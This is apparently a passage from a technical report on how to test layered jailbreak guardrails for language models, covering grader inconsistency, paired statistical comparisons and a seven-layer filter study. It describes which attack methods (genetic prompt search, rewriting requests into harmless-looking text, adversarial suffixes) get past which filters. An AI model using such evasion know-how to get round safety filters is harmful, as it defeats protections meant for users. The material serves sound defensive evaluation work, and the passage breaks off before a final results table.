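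Even a grader that always returns a verdict may not give the same one twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of gradings in which the same grader received identical material at temperature zero. The score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and in 4.7% the label switched between success and failure. At that rate, if 1,000 attacks drew identical responses under two configurations, about 47 would appear to change outcome only because the grader was inconsistent. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore graded each distinct response five times, took the majority verdict and reused it wherever exactly the same text appeared.

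Giving identical responses the same grade removes false differences between them, but it doesn't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. To correct those errors, a tester needs human labels for a sample of responses from both configurations, plus some extra labels for attacks whose outcome appears to have changed.

When Arize's document check removes a poisoned article, the test records a failed attack without using a grader. Arize found that a grader sometimes mistook an ordinary closing line in such replies for obedience to the missing instruction. Skipping the grader is safe because the check removes the whole article. If a layer removed only the sentences it recognised as an attack, the remaining text could still contain one, and the reply would need grading.

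### The same prompt, a different response

A model's response can change even when the prompt and settings stay the same. Testers usually try to prevent this with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 identical prompts this way, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The typical differing pair matched for 448 characters and then diverged into two coherent texts.

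The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. A machine that keeps four digits gets 1000 if it adds 0.4 to 1000 twice, but 1001 if it adds the two small numbers together first. The result would still be the same every time if the order never changed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. This slightly shifts the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different token.

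*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolated this effect with one prompt and one model, Qwen3-8B. The prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different response, which diverged at the 58th token. A test of one prompt can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a larger batch doesn't necessarily increase the risk.

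A tester who runs the model locally can reduce variation between runs by keeping the batches the same or using more precise numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of hardware and batch size and found almost no variation with 32-bit numbers, but a great deal with a common 16-bit format. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the batches or the number format. Responses can vary without changing the outcome, as when two refusals are worded differently. But an attack that is close to succeeding may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a tester should repeat a run before attributing the change to a layer.

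### An attack stopped for the wrong reason

A layer can also stop an attack by accident. Hong and colleagues' testing toolkit includes two simple filters, one for prompts and one for responses. The response filter has a list of ten forbidden terms, such as "weapon" and "malware", apparently meant to block responses that contain any of them. But before checking the list, the filter runs the refusal-phrase grader described above as its default judge. The grader returns 1 when it finds no refusal phrase, and the filter then replaces the whole response with a refusal.

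The filter can therefore block a response for not looking like a refusal, even if the response contains none of the forbidden terms. Ordinary helpful answers don't look like refusals either, so the filter can block them too. The prompt filter uses the same judge, so it can discard a harmless question for not containing a refusal. Hong and colleagues disclose this in an implementation note.

The response filter cut the average attack success rate on six commercial models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the lowest of the five defences tested on them, but accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points. The attacks did fail, so 2.7% is the correct attack success rate for that configuration, though it is poor evidence that a list of forbidden terms works. If the operator repaired the default judge, many attacks might get through again, and the repair would look like a regression.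 Testers can detect this kind of fault by running harmless requests and find its cause by logging which rule triggered each block.

### What to log

A guardrail's block and a model's refusal can look alike to the user, so testers have to log them separately. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an easy way to tell them apart. A guardrail usually replaces the model's response with a fixed message when it blocks a prompt, so a tester can search for that exact text to find the blocks and attribute other refusals to the model. In that study, the guardrail's share of all refusals was 0%, 45% or 99%, depending on the case.

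A large share of stopped attacks doesn't prove that the guardrail was needed. In the 99% case, between 25% and 48% of attacks succeeded without the guardrail and 1% succeeded with it, so at least half were already failing. A tester can identify those attacks from saved results of runs without a guardrail.

When a guardrail has several layers, it is harder to measure what each one contributes, because a live guardrail often stops at the first block. Suppose a pattern filter would block 40 of 100 attacks and a classifier would block 70, including 30 that both would block. If the pattern filter runs first, the log shows 40 blocks for each layer. If the classifier runs first, the log shows 70 blocks for the classifier and 10 for the pattern filter. Running every layer on every attack gives the same counts in either order: 10 attacks that only the pattern filter blocks, 40 that only the classifier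 blocks, 30 that both block and 20 that neither blocks.

To test layers that check responses, the tester also has to let the model answer attacks that an input layer blocked. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved one response from the unprotected model for each of their 970 prompts and had Jev score all 774 that were not refusals. In normal use, one of their configurations would have sent only 79 responses for review. Because they saved every score, they could work out, without running the model again, what any other thresholds would have done. Every configuration was also tested on the same responses, so none of the differences between configurations came from the model changing its answer.

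*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a narrower test, of the output layer alone. Many attacks never reached that layer, so the test used only jailbreaks that had got past the input layer and drawn an unsafe response. The result measures what the output layer adds behind that particular input layer. If the operator replaces the input layer, different attacks will get past it and the figure may no longer hold.

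Saved responses are reliable only for layers that either block a text or pass it on unchanged. If a layer rewrites the prompt or removes a document, the tester has to run the model again on the altered text. If the model can send emails or change files, the tester should let blocked attacks continue only in an isolated copy of the system, where they can do no damage.

For each attack and configuration, the log should contain:

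- the final outcome, with abstentions and technical errors kept separate (an empty response may be a crash, although Cognetti and Krishnamachari's rules count it as a non-answer);
- the exact text each layer received and its decision, including any removal or rewriting, with the score, the threshold and the rule that caused it;
- the model's response before any output layer changed or replaced it;
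- the response and outcome for the same attack without a guardrail;
- the grader's version and instructions, everything it received, and each of its verdicts.

Arize's tutorial keeps much of this in one record per request, which lists each layer's decision under the final outcome. It leaves the grader's calls out of these records because they would inflate the chatbot's apparent cost.

With such a log, a tester can credit a stop to a single layer if the attack succeeds on the undefended model and no other layer blocks or disarms it. If two layers each block the attack, they share the credit, because removing either one leaves the attack blocked. If the undefended model refuses the attack, a layer's block is only a backup, and the tester can use the log to find these attacks and rerun them when the operator changes the model.

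## Comparing a configuration with and without a layer

In a paired comparison, two configurations receive the same inputs and the tester matches the outcomes input by input. Suppose an operator has a surface layer in place and wants to know what a semantic layer would add. The old configuration contains the surface layer alone, and the new one contains both. The tester works through six steps:

1. Freeze everything except the new layer: the protected model and its settings, the existing layers and their thresholds, the combining rule, the engine and the grader.
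2. Send every attack in one version of the corpus to both configurations, with the same number of attempts per attack.
3. Match the two outcomes of each attack and count four groups: attacks that both configurations stop, that only the new one stops, that only the old one stops, and that neither stops.
4. Send the same attacks to the model with no guardrail.
5. Send harmless requests through all three set-ups and match those outcomes too.
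6. Repeat the runs, and also compare the old configuration with itself, to see how many outcomes change when nothing else does.

Both configurations should face the same number of attempts because an attack with ten tries has more chances to succeed than an attack with one. Comparing results from unequal numbers of attempts would be the kind of apples-to-oranges comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues warn against.

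Freezing is hardest with a hosted model, because its provider can change it between runs. The tests can also trigger a change. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated policy violations. If the tester runs the old configuration on Monday and the new one from the same account on Tuesday, attacks blocked by the provider's stricter filters may be attributed to the new layer. Alternating between the configurations, attack by attack, exposes both to any such change.

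The run without a guardrail shows which attacks needed stopping. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's runs with Vicuna-7B as the protected model, the likelihood filter and one of the probes blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so their outcomes were identical to the undefended model's and reflected only the model's behavior. Comparing the two layers only with each other would have suggested that they shared a weakness.

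Among harmless requests, the regressions are those that the old configuration answers and the new one refuses. The run without a guardrail also shows which harmless requests the model refuses by itself.

### A worked example with 200 attacks

Suppose the corpus has 200 attacks. The surface layer alone stops 140 of them, and both layers together stop 165. Matching the outcomes gives this table:

| | New configuration stops it | New configuration lets it through | Total |
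|---|---|---|---|
| Old configuration stops it | 134 | 6 | 140 |
| Old configuration lets it through | 31 | 29 | 60 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

The attack success rate falls from 30% to 17.5%, and the number of blocked attacks rises from 140 to 165. The new configuration blocks 31 attacks that used to succeed and lets through 6 that used to be blocked, for a net gain of 25. These 6 regressions can't be seen from the totals alone.

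McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, is the usual way to check whether a net gain could be due to chance. It uses only the 37 attacks whose outcome changed, because the other 163 don't favour either configuration. If the new layer made no difference on balance, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of exactly *k* losses would then be C(37, *k*) ÷ 2³⁷, where C(37, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 37 changes are losses.

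To get the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the real one, the tester adds up the probabilities of 0 to 6 losses. The test is two-sided, meaning that it also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, so the tester doubles the sum:

p = 2 × (1 + 37 + 666 + 7,770 + 66,045 + 435,897 + 2,324,784) ÷ 2³⁷ = 2 × 2,835,200 ÷ 137,438,953,472 ≈ 0.00004

A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the layer had no net effect. This version of the test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. McNemar's original used an approximation, which is less reliable when few outcomes change.

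The test measures the net change and does not excuse the six regressions. A layer with 100 gains and 40 losses would have an even smaller p-value, below 0.000001, although it let through far more attacks that used to fail. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version to detect whether a modified model has become worse. Applied to the 200 attacks, it would raise no alarm, because the gains far outnumber the losses. An operator who wants to know about the six has to list them and look at each one. (Their causes and handling come later.)

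With few changed outcomes, the test can detect only a very one-sided effect. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 inputs, where a new method fixes eight and breaks one, which gives p ≈ 0.04. Five gains and no losses give 0.06, so a comparison with fewer than six changed outcomes can't produce a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05.

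### What two percentages leave out

The same two rates, 70% and 82.5% of attacks stopped, could come from 25 gains and no regressions or from 60 gains and 35 regressions. The p-value would be about 0.00000006 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

Unpaired percentages also make the net gain look less certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

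√(SE_old² + SE_new²)

and for matched results it is

√(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × *r* × SE_old × SE_new)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of outcomes. Attacks that are hard for one configuration to stop tend to be hard for the other, so *r* is usually positive and the matched error is smaller. In the example, *r* is 0.53. The standard error falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the gain of 12.5 points narrows from about 4 to 21 points to about 7 to 18. The advantage can be larger. Kübler and colleagues estimate that in typical comparisons between a model and its compressed version, ignoring the pairing overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2.

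Alotaibi and Ahmed applied McNemar's test to a perturbation layer, which makes four copies of each prompt, changes some characters in each, and has the model answer all four. The user gets a refusal if most of the answers are refusals, and otherwise gets one of the other answers. The researchers made 300 attack attempts without the layer and 300 with it, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 65%. When they matched the attempts, 43 succeeded only without the layer and 15 only with it, for an exact p-value of 0.0003. Without the matching, the two percentages and the number of attempts would give a p-value of about 0.02.

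The 15 attempts may not be regressions, because the two sides received different prompts. An automated attack searched for a prompt separately with and without the layer, and the researchers matched the results by harmful request and by run. When they later gave both sides identical prompts, the layer lowered the attack's success rate by more. The rate fell from 76% to 54% on the 100 prompts found against the undefended model, and from 74% to 60% on the 100 found against the layer itself. The first comparison showed a drop of only 9 points, as one would expect if the attacker had partly adapted to the layer. That comparison is therefore more useful for judging how the layer performs against an attacker who adapts, while the identical prompts better show its effect on a given input.

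### Noise and repeated runs

Some of the 37 changes may have nothing to do with the new layer. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the outcomes on their tests switched between right and wrong. When they changed only the hardware or software that ran the model, up to 2.8% switched. At those rates, between three and six of 200 outcomes would change by chance, and about half of those would look like regressions. Their tests were benchmark questions with clear answers, so results may be noisier for attacks that a grader has to judge.

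The tester can measure this noise by running the old configuration twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model. If two runs of the old configuration show two apparent regressions and the comparison with the new configuration shows six, some of the six are probably noise.

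The tester then reruns each of the six attacks, say five times on each configuration. An attack that the old configuration stops every time and the new one never stops is a real regression. An attack that succeeds about half the time on both was never reliably stopped. The tester should judge by the new runs alone. They picked these attacks because the outcomes changed in the first run, so that run overstates the difference.

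Repeated runs of the same attack tend to give similar outcomes. If 200 attacks are run five times each, a formula that treats all 1,000 outcomes as independent will give a confidence interval that is too narrow. Before calculating the interval, the tester should reduce the repeats to one result per attack, using a rule fixed in advance. If attackers can retry in the setting being tested, a suitable rule is to count an attack as stopped only if it fails in every run. Using the majority result is better for isolating the layer's typical effect.

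Near-copies of one attack cause the same problem, as do several searches for the same harmful request. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts were three searches for each of 100 requests, and the request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. The p-value of 0.0003 was calculated as if every changed attempt were independent, so it may overstate how well the result would carry over to new requests.

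Repeating each attack helps more when the responses vary more from run to run. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer ranges from zero to one across the questions, running each question twice instead of once cut the variance of the estimated score by a third, and running it four times cut the variance by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few runs of each attack, money is better spent on adding new attacks.

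He also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in the results, because this changes the model's behaviour. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time can get it right every time at a lower temperature. Similarly, an attack that gets past a guardrail 40% of the time in use might never succeed in a test run at a lower temperature. Testers who want to know how the deployed system behaves should therefore keep its normal temperature and repeat the runs.

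Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping inputs whose outcomes are unlikely to change. McNemar's test ignores unchanged outcomes, so leaving them out doesn't affect its result. The advice is riskier for guardrails. Outcomes seem unlikely to change for attacks that the old configuration stops easily, but a tester who drops those attacks could miss the regressions they need to find.

### Adding a layer, removing a layer, and testing every combination

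The comparison so far adds one layer to an existing base. A tester can also remove one layer from the full filter, and the two designs can give very different results. In the earlier example, a pattern filter blocks 40 of 100 attacks and a classifier blocks 70, with 30 blocked by both. If every attack would succeed against the bare model, adding the pattern filter to it stops 40. Removing the pattern filter from the full filter lets through only 10 more, because the classifier still blocks the other 30.

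Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter had a much larger effect alone than when added to other layers. Alone, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 19.2% across five attacks. Adding it to three other input layers raised the reduction only from 94.2% to 95.4%.

Adding a layer to the configuration an operator already uses shows whether the layer is worth buying or building. Removing an existing layer shows what the operator would lose by switching it off. But if two classifiers block the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an operator who concludes that both are useless and switches both off will lose the protection they provided.

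An interaction occurs when a layer's effect depends on which other layers are present. To measure it for two layers, the tester needs four configurations: neither layer, each one alone, and both. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study has the same structure if their six other layers count as one block beside the guard model:

| | Without the guard model | With the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the six other layers | 74% | 3% |
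| With the six other layers | 57% | 2% |

The six layers lowered the attack success rate by 17 points without the guard model and by about 1 point with it. Much of this difference arises because the guard model left only 3 points for the other layers to remove. The results also come from separate attack searches for each configuration. Still, the test can hardly detect what the other six layers do when the guard model is present, which is why the researchers also ran the stack without it.

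Other interactions produce effects that no layer has by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless requests through each of the seven layers separately, and at least one layer refused 60 of them. The assembled filter refused 83. No single layer had refused 23 of these, so only a test of the assembled filter would find them. Every set-up received the same requests, so differences between attack searches can't explain the extra refusals. Two of the layers change how the model generates its answer, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused alone.

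Testing every combination shows all such interactions but soon requires too many tests to be practical. Seven layers make 128 combinations, and the 15 defences in Luo and Han's study would make 32,768. Testing different orders adds still more, and order can affect the result. With two layers that modify the prompt, one order reduced attack success by 21.9% and the other by 30.5%. Luo and Han therefore looked for good combinations at each stage of the system and then combined the best ones across stages. They acknowledge that this can miss two layers that do poorly separately but well together.

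The complete log described earlier removes much of this work. Only layers that change the text or the model's generation need actual runs. There are usually few of these, so a tester can often run every combination of them and calculate the other results from the log.

### Rates near zero

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly when few attacks succeed, as with a good filter. The formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of attacks. In one run of Alotaibi and Ahmed's full filter, 2 of 100 attacks succeeded, which gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a success rate can't be negative. If no attacks succeed, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the filter is certain to stop every attack.

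The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the expected chance error from that possible true rate instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 successes in 100, this gives about 0.6% to 7.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated datasets with between 3 and 100 items. The usual intervals often contained the true rate less frequently than they should, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remained reliable even on the small datasets.

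When no attack succeeds, the useful figure is an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attacks would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n*. Alotaibi and Ahmed had no success in 300 attempts against the full filter around Llama-2, so the bound is about 1%. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.3%, because that interval allows for error on both sides.) But these were again three attempts at each of 100 requests. If the three always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 100 attempts, and the bound would be 3%.

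The researchers report that they found no successful attack within their search budget. That wording is right because the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

The same methods apply to regressions. In the 200-attack example, the new configuration missed 6 of the 140 attacks that the old one stopped, or 4.3%, with a Wilson interval from 2% to 9%. If it had missed none, the true share could still be as high as 2%.

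### Many comparisons at once

A tester who divides the corpus into attack families usually wants to test each family separately. If the new layer had no effect, each test would still have up to a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Across twelve independent families, the chance of at least one false positive can reach 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve families, a p-value would have to be below about 0.004 to count as significant. This limits false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, especially in small families. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons of many models from a table of item-by-item results.

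Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get one overall answer. A tester can pool the changed outcomes from every group into a single McNemar test, which works best when a change affects most groups alike. The tester can also combine the p-values from separate tests of each group with Fisher's method. The third option is to take the group with the largest relative loss and use simulated coin tosses to estimate how often chance would produce a loss that large in any group. This test is the best choice if the tester fears that a new layer has badly damaged protection against one family. Running all three tests and treating a significant result from any of them as an alarm can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

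Repeated experiments also make it tempting to report only the most favorable result. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled three independent runs of each comparison into one test. Reporting the smallest of three separate p-values would have roughly tripled the risk of finding a difference where none existed.

These corrections apply to claims about rates, such as "the layer weakens protection against encoded attacks". If the old configuration stops a single attack in every repeat and the new one never stops it, that counts as a regression even without a significant family-wide result.

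### A grid of 48 configurations

The number of comparisons grows quickly when someone searches for the best configuration. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested a grid of configurations around the small model Mistral-7B. The system prompt could include any, all or none of four safety instructions, which gives 16 combinations. Abdulkadir ran each combination without an output filter and with each of two versions of a classifier that replaces harmful responses with a refusal, one acting at a harm score of 0.5 and the other at 0.8.

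Each configuration received 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests, and he recorded the time per request. These six configurations show the effects of the filter and of the full set of instructions (the times are averages over the three sets):

| Safety instructions | Filter threshold | Malware attacks succeeding | Jailbreaks succeeding | Harmless requests with a flagged response | Seconds per request |
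|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% | 8.6 |
| None | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% | 8.7 |
| None | 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% | 8.6 |
| All four | No filter | 50% | 96% | 32% | 7.8 |
| All four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% | 7.7 |
| All four | 0.8 | 44% | 94% | 24% | 7.9 |

The layout is a good model for an operator because it shows protection, handling of harmless requests and delay side by side. The filter itself took only about a tenth of a second. No configuration was best on every measure, so the choice depends on how much the operator values each one.

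The numbers are much weaker than the design. Abdulkadir calls the 0.8 version "strict" and the 0.5 version "mild", but a filter that acts at 0.5 replaces more responses, so on identical responses it should do at least as well against attacks. Without safety instructions, the 0.5 version did worse on malware, at 44% against 38% for the 0.8 version. The difference is three prompts, and each configuration generated its own responses with some randomness, so chance could easily explain it.

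The full grid repeats this comparison under many combinations of instructions. Averaged over those combinations, malware attacks succeeded 50% of the time without a filter, 47% with the 0.8 filter and 44% with the 0.5 filter. This is the expected order, and the benefit of the "strict" filter shrinks from 10 points in the table to about 3.

The same classifier filtered the responses and graded them, and Abdulkadir acknowledges that the two uses share any blind spot. If the grading also used a threshold of 0.5, the mild filter would already have replaced every response that the grader would call harmful. The 90% of jailbreaks that still counted as successes would then be stock refusals, which the classifier flagged because it judged them together with the attack prompt.

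The column for harmless requests counts those whose final response the classifier labeled harmful, rather than false refusals, so a filter can improve its score by replacing a good answer with a refusal. The mild filter lowered this figure from 42% to 22%. With a grading threshold of 0.5, it would have had to refuse about 42% of the harmless requests to achieve that reduction. A count of unanswered requests would have shown these refusals.

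Picking a winner from such a grid adds another bias. Comparing 47 configurations with the unprotected one on three rates makes 141 comparisons, and about seven could have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The best score is also likely to be partly luck. Abdulkadir also tried a faster search with a program called Optuna, which tested 24 configurations on only 10 prompts from each set. He then scored the best five on all 50. The larger sets reduce the noise, but they include the prompts used to choose those five. A fairer check would run the winner and the old configuration on attacks and harmless requests that weren't used to choose the winner, and compare their outcomes prompt by prompt.

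## Which attacks surface and semantic layers stop, alone and together

Researchers who combine classifiers measure how often the classifiers fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no such measurement for any pair of language-model safeguards, so they made one for a seven-layer filter.

### Seven layers and two attack families

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Measures how predictable the prompt's wording is and blocks improbable text | Surface |
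| Token-anomaly filter | Looks for unusual tokens with a statistic that needs no language model | Surface |
| Guard model | Labels the prompt and the response safe or unsafe, using a language model with 8 billion parameters | Semantic |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the protected model's internal signals about halfway through its calculation | Internal signals |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same near the start of the calculation | Internal signals |
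| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a fixed system prompt that makes refusals more likely | Changes the response |
| Perturbation layer | Has the model answer four altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | Changes the response |

The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both small and old. Alotaibi and Ahmed made Vicuna their main test because it refuses much less readily than Llama-2. If nearly every attack fails, too few succeed to show which layers miss the same attacks.

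The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each in several forms. One form was the plain request, and another added to the end a fixed string of characters that an automated search had produced earlier. The other forms came from two attack families that adapt to the layer they target.

One of these families is a genetic search, which improves a population of prompts by selection and random change. Each prompt is the harmful request preceded by a few introductory sentences from a pool of 30. The program scores a prompt by how likely the model is to begin its response by agreeing. In each of 30 rounds, it keeps the best quarter of its 24 prompts and produces the rest by recombining sentences and swapping, adding or dropping one. The prompts always read as normal prose because every sentence in the pool does.

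In the other family, a second language model reads the protected model's reply and rewrites the attack, making four parallel attempts over six rounds. This takes about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

Both programs rank a prompt that the layer blocks below every prompt that it passes, however well the blocked prompt would have worked on the model. The genetic search also starts from the prompts it had already found against the bare model, so it gets more search time against a layer than without one. A layer can therefore appear to raise the attack success rate slightly without doing any harm. The researchers ran every search three times with different random choices, which gives 300 attempts per layer for each attack family.

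### What each layer blocked

The block rates on Vicuna differ sharply between types of attack:

| Layer | Fluent prompts from the genetic search | Fixed suffix | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% |

With the same threshold throughout, the likelihood filter stopped every prompt with the machine-made suffix and none of the others. Testing it with only suffix attacks or only fluent attacks would therefore make it look perfect or useless.

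The middle-layer probe had a similar weakness, although it responds to more than wording. On plain text it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time. But the genetic search found introductory sentences that lowered its scores enough to keep all 300 attack prompts under the threshold. The early-layer probe was worse even before the search. It distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting a text's topic or source.

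Only the guard model did well against all three types. It and the two surface layers had the same block rates with Llama-2, because they inspect the prompt without using the protected model. The probes' rates changed. The middle-layer probe blocked about half of the fluent prompts on Llama-2, but these were requests for which the search had found no prompt that could pass the probe, and all but one of them had also failed against the bare model.

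The attack success rates on Vicuna were:

| Layer in place | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model | Fixed suffix | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 32% | 7% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 3% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
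| Perturbation layer | 65% | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter blocked all 100 suffix prompts, but only 32% of them would have succeeded without it. The guard model blocked 98% of the plain requests, but only 7% of those would have succeeded without it. Against the genetic search, the guard model made by far the largest difference. Of the other layers, only the perturbation layer changed the success rate by more than the margin of error.

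### A weaker attack that did better against the guard model

The rewriting attack succeeded less often than the genetic search against the bare model (22% compared with 74%) and against six of the seven layers. The exception was the guard model, where rewriting succeeded 19.3% of the time (95% interval 15% to 24%) and the genetic search 3% (2% to 6%). There, 55 attempts succeeded only with rewriting and 6 only with the genetic search.

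Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this difference to how each attack changes the prompt. The genetic search can change only the sentences around a request, so the request keeps its original wording and the guard model classifies the combination as a jailbreak attempt. The rewriting attack changes the request itself into something that looks harmless, and it often needs only a few tries. The amount of searching can't explain the difference, because the rewriting attack tried a thirtieth as many prompts as the genetic search.

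They add that the guard model isn't useless, because about 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against it. But 78% failed against Vicuna with no layer, so the guard model prevented a net 9 successes in 300 attempts. It may have prevented more, because the attacker adapted to it and would have sent different prompts without it. Still, these results give little evidence that the guard model reduced the success of this attack, while it cut the success of the genetic search by 71 percentage points.

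The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, made no difference against the genetic search, but it cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 7%, the lowest of any layer. A team that tested only with the genetic search would keep the guard model and drop the priming prompt, while a team that tested only with the rewriting attack would probably do the reverse.

Wang and colleagues warn that checks on the user's input may miss attacks that hide a harmful aim in innocent-looking text. The rewriting attack in this study got through even though the guard model checked responses as well as prompts. Checking responses should help because the answer has to contain the harmful content even if the request conceals it.

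### When two layers fail together

Suppose an operator wants to know whether two layers have the same weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that testers often confuse:

- **Requests reachable past each layer.** The attacker writes a separate prompt for each layer. A request counts as reachable past both if each layer fails against its own prompt.
- **Prompts that defeat both layers.** Both layers receive the same prompt, and the tester counts how often both fail.
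- **Success against the assembled filter.** The attacker searches for a prompt that gets the harmful result with every layer running.

A request for help with fraud, wrapped in a fluent story, may pass a likelihood filter but be caught by a guard model. The same request rewritten with odd spelling may pass the guard model but be caught by the likelihood filter. In that case, each layer alone misses one version of the request, but the two together stop both.

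For two layers that receive the same prompts, there is an exact formula for their joint failures. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the attack success rates with each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of outcomes, then the share of attacks that defeat both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose 40% of attacks succeed against one layer and 30% against the other. If the layers' failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both fail on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of attacks. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.21), or about 0.11, and both fail on about 23%, compared with 30% for the better layer alone. Correlation reduces the benefit of adding a second layer, but the benefit disappears only when every attack that defeats the better layer also defeats the other. In this example, that happens when ρ is about 0.80.

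The formula describes layers that check the same text, so it doesn't apply directly if one layer rewrites the prompt before the other receives it.

#### The same requests

When the genetic search attacked each layer separately, the outcomes for any two layers, excluding the guard model, had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show that the layers share weaknesses, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found an average correlation of 0.62 between separate runs of the search against the bare model. No pair of layers was clearly above that level.

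Most of the agreement between these layers arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever layer is in place. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the bare model lowered the layers' average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17. The researchers conclude only that they can't use this experiment to attribute the layers' shared failures to how the layers work, not that the layers are independent.

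The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion. On Llama-2, too few attacks succeeded for a reliable comparison, and the result changed with the number of runs. After two runs against the bare model, the baseline was 0.50 and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that.

#### The same prompts

The shared-prompt test is closer to the paired comparisons in this report. It used the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, run once each, with seven targeting single layers and one targeting the bare model. Every layer was tested on all 800 prompts, with Vicuna as the model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

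On a fixed set of attacks, 73.5% of the prompts succeeded against the likelihood filter (the surface layer) alone, the same as with no filter, and 1.4% succeeded against the guard model (the semantic layer) alone. The likelihood filter blocked none of these prompts and neither layer changes the text, so using both would also let 1.4% succeed. Adding the guard model to the likelihood filter would therefore lower the success rate by about 72 percentage points, while adding the likelihood filter to the guard model would not lower it at all.

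The likelihood filter stopped all the suffix attacks, but none succeeded against the guard model either, so adding the filter to the guard model gave no extra protection against them. In these tests, the best reason to put the filter in front of the guard model would be to save computation by blocking suffix attacks early.

The prompts also worked about equally well regardless of which layer the search had targeted. With the guard model excluded, layers failed on 71.7% of the prompts written for them and 69.5% of those written for other layers or the bare model. This is weak evidence that attacks transfer easily between defences, because four of the layers blocked few or none of these prompts, so the search had little or nothing to adapt to.

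### From single layers to the whole filter

To attack the assembled filter, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search with every layer in place and let any one layer block. They compared the result with a prediction from the single-layer tests, which counted a request as reachable only if the separate searches had succeeded against every layer. The results on Vicuna were:

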